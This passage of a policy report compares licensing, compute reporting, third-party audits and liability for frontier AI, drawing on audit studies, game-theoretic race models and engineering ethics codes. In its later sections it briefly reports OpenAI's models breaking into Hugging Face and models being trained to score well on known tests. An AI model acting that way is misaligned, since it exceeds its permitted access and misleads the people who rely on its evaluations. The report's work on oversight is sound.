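The Gujarat trial gives strong reason to be wary of frontier AI auditors, who would also want their clients to hire them again. It is much weaker evidence about how much honest AI audits would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its developer, so two honest auditors might disagree.

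Rechecking an audit would be easier for AI than for factories in one respect. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second auditor can repeat the first auditor's tests. Random rechecks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants to get a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish the audit, and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no limit on how biased the tool may be, whereas the Gujarat regulator could act on a bad audit.

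For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked whether 391 employers had posted audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices, including 11 that had posted both.

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the tool largely decides the outcome, for example when the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Each employer judges for itself whether that is true, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

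Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no tool that requires an audit, or has put the audit where a job seeker won't find it. Their sample came mostly from employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the rate could differ elsewhere.

The city relies on complaints to enforce the audit law, but applicants rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published. An employer with a biased tool may also be safer ignoring the law. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes their suggestion that lawyers may advise companies that breaking the law is less risky than publishing evidence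 for such a lawsuit.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were that low. The study could not determine whether most of the tools are fair by this measure or employers with bad results kept them private.

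For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it did not define key terms.

A frontier audit law would probably avoid the worst of this. It would cover so few developers that a journalist could check for missing audits in an afternoon. A legal compute threshold would also leave companies less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, although no outsider can yet verify their compute figures. New York put the duty on employers, who mostly rent their software and can't see how it works, while a frontier law would put it on the company that built the model. The study shows that an audit law can fail badly when companies decide whether it covers them, but it did not test whether audits make software fairer, let alone whether they would make AI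 safer.

### A plan for frontier audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors state how much confidence their work supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. This level matches the best current practice and is their recommended minimum for all frontier AI.

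AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, the auditor gets more confidential information, relies less on what the company says, and looks at risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would go further, but neither is feasible yet. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

So even a developer that passes at AAL-2 might have fooled its auditor. In the engineer's case, an AAL-1 auditor might see her signed form and never ask for the logs. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to ask, but a manager determined to hide the unfinished tests could supply altered logs.

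To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties and would standardise their contracts so that developers couldn't shop around for leniency. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, could take away an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat results suggest that how auditors are paid deserves at least as much attention as the assurance levels.

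Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from compulsory audits. These co-authors also know better than most people what information developers currently withhold.

### Private overseers that compete

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify that AI developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

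Ball argues that an ordinary regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows how best to oversee AI. Private bodies could try different technical standards and methods of checking, and compete on cost. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

Developers could choose the most lenient body, as Gujarat's plants could choose a lenient auditor. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the bodies it authorised. But to tell an efficient body from a lax one, officials would need some of the expertise that Ball doubts a central regulator could keep up to date.

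The plan's effect also depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. They will accept demanding checks in exchange for protection if they expect to lose large lawsuits, but few will join if they expect to win. Those that do join have less reason to prevent misuse that their overseer fails to notice, because the victims can no longer sue them for it. The plan therefore reduces harm only if the checks prevent more of it than the threat of lawsuits would have.

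### Audit duties in state and federal law

Legislators have struggled to pass audit requirements. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits. The July 2025 amendments to its successor, SB 53, added a yearly audit, starting only in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. New York's RAISE Act also required independent audits when it first passed the legislature in 2025, but MultiState reports that neither state's final law kept the requirement.

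Illinois succeeded a year later with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit duty begins in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue a developer for skipping its audit.

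The law could have effects well beyond Illinois. Developers generally sell the same models in every state, so fixing a fault found in an Illinois audit would probably protect Californians too. But the first compulsory audits are at least a year away, so any figure for the harm they will prevent is a forecast.

Two rival bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would both rely on outside organisations to check models. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a critical report could keep a model off the market. FRONTIER sets no binding federal standards, so the effect of a critical report would depend more on which standard the verifier had used and who chose to act.

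### The White House accord of September 2026

Illinois was preparing for 2028, but the White House asked for voluntary audits much sooner. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Tech companies that signed a self-policing accord on AI development promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they worked. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord also said that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

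Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

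The accord originally had no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on some. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for its technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their first board committee reviews by then.

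The companies face no penalty for missing these dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check.

These terms don't require an outside authority to choose or pay the auditors, so the arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat. It is weaker in one way, because Gujarat's auditors had to send their reports to a regulator, while the accord requires only a review by the company's own board. The board may also never hear the most important facts. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. An auditor who interviewed those employees could have taken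 their concerns to the board.

The accord could still do some good. Anyone can check in January whether all six companies have hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will have to explain why. The auditors will also get practice before the Illinois duty begins. But since the companies can define the work and keep the results private, the accord deserves little weight in an estimate of how much harm audits will prevent.

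### Shortages, missing standards and false reassurance

Critics of compulsory audits say that too few people can do the work. This concern led California's legislators to propose a delay until 2030, whereas the White House gave the companies four weeks. But a country may need fairly few auditors. If a thorough yearly audit took 30 people four months, ten developers would need the equivalent of 100 full-time auditors. Training that many by 2028 seems possible, although AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay more. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who each lack some of the necessary skills could work in groups, and that an accreditation scheme could keep out the unqualified.

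The lack of settled standards is a harder problem, but it affects some parts of an audit more than others. An auditor can already check whether the engineer's tests had finished by Friday, who could copy the model's weights, and whether managers passed on an incident report. Judging whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous model is much harder, and an honest auditor may have to write that nobody knows. A law could start with the factual checks and add others as testing improves.

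The objection to third-party audits with the strongest evidence is that auditors depend on their clients. A legislature could address this as Gujarat's successful reform did, by having developers pay into a common fund and letting an authority assign the auditors. Relying on investors and customers to stop trusting lenient auditors is a weaker answer. That didn't happen in Gujarat before the reform, because plants had little use for a strict auditor and the regulator had stopped taking the reports seriously.

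The reform may work less well in a smaller market. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. If only three firms were qualified to audit six frontier developers, random assignment would send each firm back to the same developers every few years, giving the firm a reason to stay friendly with all of them. The authority might also hesitate to ban a bad auditor if that removed a third of the country's auditing capacity. Government staff could do some of the rechecks, which would make it easier to catch a lenient firm and to manage without it.

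Audits can also do harm by making people too confident. Suppose ten AI systems have a serious fault, and audits find and fix four of them. If hospitals and banks then rely on the approved systems twice as heavily, the six remaining faults could do as much damage as 12 would have done before, and the audits would have made matters worse. If the audits fixed nine of the ten, the same increase in trust would do little harm.

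Assurance levels and expiry dates are meant to keep people's trust in line with what the auditor checked, but they will work only if customers understand them. A hospital that buys a system with an AAL-1 audit needs to know that this is the lowest of the four levels and that the auditor relied heavily on the developer's own information.

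## Comparing the three regimes when developers compete and regulators err

An audit may reveal that a company cut its safety tests short, but the company may have done so because a rival was about to release a similar model. Any rule has to work on companies under this kind of pressure, and the officials who enforce it will make mistakes. Both problems affect licensing, compute reporting and audits differently, as well as liability, under which developers pay for harm after it happens.

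### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each must choose between being careful and being fast. The invented payoffs below show what one developer earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Developer is fast** | 4 | 2 |

A developer earns 1 more by being fast, whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose to be fast and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were careful. The payoffs leave out any harm to the public, which is the main reason for having a rule.

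A developer will be careful if it expects to lose more than 1 in penalties by being fast. If the authority catches a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed 4, since a quarter of 4 is 1. If audits raise the chance of detection to a half, a fine just over 2 is enough. Compute reporting alone raises it less, because the authority learns which developers to check but not how well they tested their models.

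Licensing removes the fast option, as long as the authority can recognise a careless application and stop an unlicensed release. Both developers then earn 3, minus what they lose by waiting for approval. If each loses less than 1, both do better under licensing than in the race. So a developer that asks for licensing isn't necessarily trying to keep out smaller rivals.

Mistakes by the authority weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose it fines 25% of fast developers but wrongly fines 5% of careful ones. Being careful then lowers the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 5. If the authority fined careful and fast developers equally often, no fine would be large enough to encourage care.

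Fines are also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose the largest possible fine is everything a developer earned. A fast developer with a careful rival has 4 to lose, so a detection rate above a quarter deters it. With a fast rival it has only 2 to lose, so the rate has to exceed a half. If the rate is between a quarter and a half, each developer will be careful only if it expects the other to be. Publishing audit results could then help even without a bigger fine, by showing each developer that its rival is careful.

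### When only the winner matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme kind of competition, in which several teams race to build a very powerful AI system. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

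A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has only added risk. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives:

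**s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1**

Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them and when they dislike one another more. They take more precautions when μ is high, meaning that differences in ability matter more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

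| | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. This is an argument for keeping compute reports confidential, since a public register of training runs would show each developer how close its rivals were, while a report to a government office need not. The case for confidentiality is weaker for audits, which mainly provide information about safety rather than ability.

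In the model, a licence that reduces competition by keeping some developers out usually increases safety, which is awkward for critics of licensing. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals, so keeping developers out can reduce safety.

The model is too simple to supply realistic probabilities. It has no regulator and no earlier accidents to learn from, and the losing teams' systems do no harm. Real AI companies sell competing systems at the same time and release new ones every few months. The model is more useful as a warning that seemingly harmless measures, such as publishing who is ahead, can change how much risk developers take.

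### Paying for harm afterwards

Under liability, a developer can release a model without permission, but a court can make it pay if the model harms someone. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has as much reason to prevent that harm as the public does, and it usually knows more about its model than any official. Safe models also don't have to wait for approval.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an economics preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), argues that this reasoning fails when developers are too optimistic. It models a single developer that can try its AI on a limited number of users before deciding whether to sell it to everyone. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, a charge equal to the harm done produces the best outcome. If the developer thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does, it expects to pay less and will release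 some models that the regulator would have held back.

Suppose that in the two-developer game, a fast release has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 30, while a careful one causes none. Full liability costs a fast developer 3 on average, more than the 1 it gains. But a developer that puts the chance at 2% expects to pay only 0.6, so it releases fast.

The regulator could instead charge developers in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this can keep a harmful model off the general market, because the regulator can set the charge high enough to take all the revenue. It works less well for the earlier trial, where the right charge depends on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't observe that, and a developer can lower its bill by pretending to be less optimistic than it is. A single charge for everyone has to suit the average developer,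 so some run trials that are too large and others too small.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a two-stage rule solves this. The regulator limits the number of users in a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the model for general release or order the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the limit applies either way. This is close to a licence with a compulsory trial, except that a developer can skip the trial if the regulator considers the risk low enough. Developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Anthropic chose a restricted release for its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

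The assumptions favour the regulator, however. The model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that is too cautious counts as right by definition. It also assumes that the regulator sets the correct limits and enforces them perfectly, and that no rival gains from the delay. The second stage is useful only if the developer can withdraw the AI model, which it can't do once the weights are public. In that case the regulator has to permit or forbid the release at the start.

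Guerreiro and colleagues expect liability to work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides roughly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment, so they don't claim that approval is always better. Those conditions may hold for many ordinary harms from AI, such as faulty software that loses a customer's data.

In a catastrophe, a company may cause more harm than it can pay for. If a company worth $200 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, at least $800 billion goes unpaid, and the company has little financial reason to care whether the harm is $1 trillion or $2 trillion. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the gap, but only if insurers will sell it, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

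Victims also have to prove their case. In October 2025, the European Union formally withdrew a proposal to make this easier, according to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026). The EU's revised product liability law covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but a claimant still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. That could be very hard for a hospital after a cyberattack if several AI models might have written the attacker's code.

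### Meeting the proxy and missing the purpose

A regulator can't directly measure the harm a developer has prevented, so most rules require something easier to check, such as a document or a test score. Companies can then meet the requirement without reducing the harm. Guha and colleagues call this kind of gap "regulatory mismatch".

For example, companies often remove any information closely linked to race or sex from a hiring tool to keep its impact ratio above 0.8, the US warning level for discrimination. The tool may then pass, but it will be worse at choosing people if the company has removed the best predictor of job performance. In another example, Nvidia responded to American export limits on fast chips by designing a slower chip for China that fell just below the threshold. Officials have to decide whether a response like that defeats the rule or is the result they wanted.

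Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model of this behaviour, which they call proxy compliance. An AI vendor chooses how easy its system is to inspect and how much effort to put into preventing harm. A customer decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. The regulator can punish the vendor only when it has evidence, much of which comes from the vendor and the customer.

The vendor makes its system just inspectable enough to meet the customer's minimum requirement, because making it easier to inspect would cost money and make a penalty more likely. If switching vendors would be expensive, the customer monitors less, because it could do little about any problems it found. The vendor is then less likely to be punished, so it does less to prevent harm, even though its paperwork is in order.

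In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when customers are locked in and there are no independent audits, and to 27% when switching becomes easier. Strong independent audits reduce it to zero even if customers stay locked in, so easier switching then adds nothing. With audits a fifth as strong and customers still locked in, the same equations give about 19%, which is lower than the 27% from easier switching alone.

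In the model, incident reporting and liability both add to the penalty the vendor expects, and the vendor does more to prevent harm as that penalty rises. But Burnat and Davidson count only effective reporting, so a duty that defines incidents narrowly, or that officials don't follow up, adds little. California's experience with the Hugging Face break-in fits this fairly well.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. The model has one vendor and no competition, and it was not fitted to data. It also assumes that audits are independent, and Burnat and Davidson warn that a ceremonial audit would be another form of proxy compliance. The customer in the example stops monitoring once strong audits begin, because no harm is left to find, but real customers might also monitor less after a weak audit.

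Test scores are a proxy too, and developers can train their models to do well on a known test. Evaluators could prevent this by keeping the questions secret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated what might happen if they did. The simulation had six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the decisions of the companies, the regulator and the funders in some runs, and simple rules made them in others.

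The study measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers who most needed the abilities being tested. When the evaluator switched from public to private tests, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 tests. It widened on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning), and did so in all ten runs with language models. In the runs with simple rules, the gap shrank on nine of the 13 tests.

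This happened because the private tests rewarded a slightly different mix of abilities. The clinical test was meant mainly to measure knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning, which the companies had worked harder to improve. Scores went up, but the models were no more useful to customers. When Dave and colleagues made the tests private but kept the same mix of abilities, the consistent pattern disappeared.

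A simulation is not evidence of real effects. Dave and colleagues chose the mix of abilities in each test themselves, and they present the results as hypotheses, not predictions about any real market. They suggested using the simulation to study audits and transparency laws but did not run those cases. Still, the result gives a licensing authority a reason to check whether its secret test measures the same abilities as the public version it replaces.

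### What each rule demands of a government

A government may be unable to carry out a rule that would work in theory. Guha and colleagues therefore consider the technical and institutional feasibility of public disclosure, registration with the government, licensing and auditing. A rule is technically feasible if engineers have agreed methods for doing what it requires, and institutionally feasible if officials have the staff, skill and authority to enforce it.

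A disclosure law can fail on technical grounds if it demands information that nobody can produce. Guha and colleagues give the example of requiring every AI system to explain its predictions, which the methods available at the time struggled to do for advanced models. Officials also need some way to verify what companies publish.

Compute reporting is a form of registration, which looks like the easiest of the four to run, but registration rules can go unenforced. The United States requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and one study of a sample of trials found that almost 55% broke the rules. Sponsors could be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late, but officials avoided imposing penalties, and a large fine that nobody imposes is not enough to make companies comply. A reporting duty can apparently still change behaviour, since some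 evidence suggests that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register.

Licensing needs more from both engineers and officials. Car regulators can design a crash test because they know what cars do, whereas a general-purpose AI model may have uses that its developer hasn't thought of. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has been trying out a system in which the first approval covers some later updates. This suggests that licensing AI is possible when the product has a narrow purpose, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models.

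The authority would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warns that a dedicated agency and clear standards would take "months, if not years" to establish. A government that may need licensing in 2028 therefore has reason to start hiring well before it decides whether to adopt it.

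Audits move much of the technical work outside government, which helps when officials are scarce. Like Brundage and colleagues, Guha and colleagues want a body to oversee the auditors. They also favour reporting of harmful incidents, since it needs relatively little government capacity and can reveal dangers that nobody listed in advance. They advise against a single new AI agency, because at least eight American agencies already regulate some uses of AI.

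Even a feasible rule can force a choice between two good aims. Checking an AI system for racial bias requires data about people's race, which privacy rules discourage agencies from collecting. In a review of 25 US agencies, 21 said that data problems had made it harder to assess whether their programmes treated groups fairly. Frontier AI has a similar conflict over openness, because publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers find its faults but also lets criminals remove its safeguards.

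### Comparing one imperfect institution with another

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the American economist Harold Demsetz criticised economists who found a fault in a real market, compared the market with an ideal arrangement, and concluded that the government should step in. He called this the "nirvana approach". Demsetz thought they should compare real institutions with one another, since the government will have faults too.

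His warning applies to both sides of the licensing dispute. Supporters who compare today's hurried releases with a wise and incorruptible authority have not shown that an actual authority would do better. Listing the delays and errors of licensing is also not enough for critics, who still have to show that companies, courts and customers would do better without it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume a regulator that never makes a mistake, which helps explain why optimism makes liability ineffective but is not enough to decide whether the US Commerce Department should approve models.

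The table compares the three instruments and liability as they might work in practice.

| | Licensing | Compute reporting | Third-party audits | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What must be true for it to work** | The authority can recognise a dangerous model and stop its release | The figures are accurate, and officials can act on them | Auditors have deep access and don't depend on pleasing the developer | Victims can trace the harm, and the developer can pay and takes the risk seriously |
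| **Main failure** | It holds back safe models or approves dangerous ones | Nobody acts on the reports | Auditors pass the clients who pay them | The harm exceeds what the developer owns |
| **Cost** | High, mostly from delay and false refusals | Low, about $12 million a year for 15 companies on the highest estimate | Moderate, mostly for skilled staff | Low until harm occurs, then legal fees and unpaid losses |
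| **Reversibility** | The authority can lift a refusal, but nobody can recall published weights | Easy to end, except that a leak is permanent | Easy to revise, though customers may already rely on a bad audit | A court can award money but can't undo a catastrophe |
| **Information it yields** | Test results before release, but little about how refused models would have behaved | Who is training large models, but not how dangerous they are | Whether the developer did what it claims | Detailed evidence about one failure, after the event |

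How easily a rule can be reversed matters most when regulators are likely to be wrong. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty after a year and lose little. A licensing system is harder to abandon, because by then it has staff, and companies that have paid to get licensed may want their rivals to have to do the same. A legislature can easily stop relying on liability alone, but if liability fails to prevent a catastrophe, it will be too late to switch.

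### How the ranking changes

No instrument is best in every situation. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of a serious AI disaster is 2% each year. Licensing would remove 60% of that risk and cost $5 billion a year, audits would remove 25% for $0.5 billion, and compute reporting would remove 5% for $0.02 billion. Liability would cost $0.1 billion and remove 30% of the risk of a $100 billion disaster, which developers could pay for, but only 5% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, which they could not. The table shows each instrument's yearly net benefit in billions of dollars.

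| | Licensing | Compute reporting | Audits | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion disaster | −3.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $1 trillion disaster | 7.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| $1 trillion disaster, unskilled regulator | −2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| $1 trillion disaster, half the risk from foreign developers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Liability does best against the smaller disaster because it costs little and developers have enough money to be worth suing. Licensing does best against the larger one, but only if the regulator is skilled and there are few foreign developers.

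In the third row, the unskilled regulator halves the effect of licensing and reporting. It also refuses more safe models, which raises the cost of licensing to $8 billion. The effect of audits falls less, from 25% to 20%, because most of the expertise is outside the government. This assumes the regulator is skilled enough to notice if auditors are passing everyone.

In all these cases, licensing is better than audits if a disaster would cost enough, but the threshold varies widely. It is about $640 billion with a skilled regulator and no foreign risk, about $1.3 trillion if half the risk is foreign, and $3.75 trillion with an unskilled regulator. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about licensing because one of them has more faith in officials.

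The last row assumes that foreign developers behave the same way regardless of the law, which may make the law look more effective than it is. In the two-developer game, if a rule makes only one developer careful, that developer earns 1 and its foreign rival, which stays fast, earns 4. Without the rule, each would have earned 2. The rule therefore makes one developer careful but also shifts customers and money to its rival, which may spend the money on its next model.

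Foreign evasion matters more for a development licence, which can stop research, than for an audit that runs alongside the developer's own tests. Guha and colleagues expect it to be a particular problem for licensing, even if allied countries adopt similar rules. Liability is also hard to enforce against foreign companies, because a court can't easily collect damages from one with no property in the country.

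An international agreement would change the ranking again. If both governments made their developers be careful, the payoffs would return to 3 each and neither country would fall behind. Each government would want proof that the other was keeping its promise. Compute reports and audits could provide some of that proof if someone outside the reporting country could check them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, agreements that reduce enmity also make the race safer, because each team has less to lose if a rival wins.

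### Using the instruments together

Weak penalties can work in combination. In the two-developer game, an audit that has a 25% chance of catching a fast developer, backed by a fine of 2, creates an expected penalty of 0.5. Liability adds 0.6 for the optimistic developer, which puts the chance of harm at 2%. Neither penalty alone is enough to make that developer choose to be careful, but the combined penalty of 1.1 is. A legislature that can't pass a large fine may therefore get a similar result by combining two modest measures.

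Reporting makes the other instruments easier to run. Guha and colleagues point out that officials who receive incident reports need to know whether two reports concern the same AI system. A register gives each system a name and a responsible company. American arms export law already works in steps like this. A company generally has to register before it can apply for an export licence, and registration alone gives it no right to export.

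A law could require short reports above a low compute threshold, audits for the largest developers, and licences only for models that showed a dangerous ability in testing. Most safe models would then skip the approval queue, so the authority's few experts could spend longer on each application. However, a dangerous model that passed the earlier checks would not need a licence either.

Some rules work against each other when combined. A victim could use an honest audit report as evidence in court, so a developer that fears lawsuits may try to keep its auditor from writing anything down. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting the use of the report against a developer that promptly fixed the reported fault, while allowing its full use against one that ignored the warning.

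A licence that protected developers from lawsuits would weaken liability, as Ball's plan for private overseers would. Keeping developers liable after approval avoids this, although they will object that they followed the government's standard. That objection is fair when the authority specified the safeguard that failed, but much weaker when the developer knew about a danger and left it out of the application.

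Adding a second instrument also achieves little if it uses the same evidence as the first. If the licensing authority, the auditor and the court all rely on the developer's own test logs, one altered log could mislead all three. At least one of them needs to run its own tests.

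## Ethical norms for engineers and executives

Penalties can encourage a developer's staff to keep honest records, but a lot also depends on what engineers and executives think they owe other people. Professional societies have written down some of these obligations.

### What the codes ask of engineers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society for people who work in computing. In its current code of ethics, ACM (2018) tells them to avoid harm, to report signs of risk, and to be open with the right people about a system's limitations. Making deliberately false claims or falsifying data violates the code. Members of IEEE, an engineering society, promise to put public safety first and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public".

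The two societies also wrote a joint code for software engineers, which is stricter about claims. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (Wright, 2007) quotes its rule against claims that people might reasonably suppose to be "speculative, vacuous, deceptive, misleading, or doubtful", even if they aren't false. Much AI advertising would probably break that rule.

Under any of these codes, the engineer with the half-finished tests can't sign a form stating that they are complete, and she should tell someone who can act on the problem. If her company's leaders ignore a serious risk, ACM accepts that she may have to "blow the whistle". It also warns that careless reports can do harm, so she should check her facts first. She may disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law, the company's rules or the code, but only to appropriate authorities. She could probably send the test logs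 to a regulator, but not post them online.

ACM asks makers of machine learning systems to take extraordinary care. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess those risks frequently while people use it, or not deploy it. Frontier models fit this description, so a company could release one and comply by reassessing its risks often. But ACM does not specify how often, or what result should make the company withdraw the model.

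The codes help least with the largest question, whether to build the technology at all. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who led the work on the ACM code, as answering "No, I should not" to the question of whether programmers should facilitate things that are bad for society. That answer is enough to rule out writing a program that steals passwords, but it doesn't help an engineer who thinks advanced AI might cure most diseases and might also kill everyone.

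### Executives, owners and the public

ACM holds leaders to a higher standard than other staff. It says they should reward people for following ethical policies and must not design a process that tends to enable violations. For example, a release form might enable violations if it has a box for "tests complete" but no way to report unfinished tests. IEEE members promise not to retaliate against people who report a violation.

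An executive's public claims can mislead even when they are true. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend. But the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model does something they don't intend. An executive who told customers only about the improvement would mislead them about the risk.

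Safety staff can be wrong, so executives sometimes have good reason to overrule them. An executive who releases a model against their advice should, however, record the advice, explain the decision and let the staff take their concerns to the board. Pressing the staff to change their findings is much worse than overruling them, because it deceives everyone who relies on those findings.

Executives also have duties to the owners, who want a return on their money. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside the owners' profits. This status allows them to give up some profit for safety but doesn't specify how much.

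The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society lets companies pursue profit because competition usually leads them to make what people want at a low cost. Competition fails to do this when a company can push its costs onto outsiders or knows much more than its customers. Governments regulate to correct such market failures, but laws are costly to write and enforce, so they leave gaps. Heath argues that companies shouldn't profit from those gaps, because the usual justification for profit doesn't apply there. He also argues that they shouldn't oppose regulation that would correct a market failure.

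Frontier AI has both problems. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another company had to stop the attack, and customers usually can't see how well a developer tested its model. On Heath's view, it is therefore wrong for a developer to get ahead by cutting its tests short, even if no law requires them, but fine to beat a rival with a better or cheaper product.

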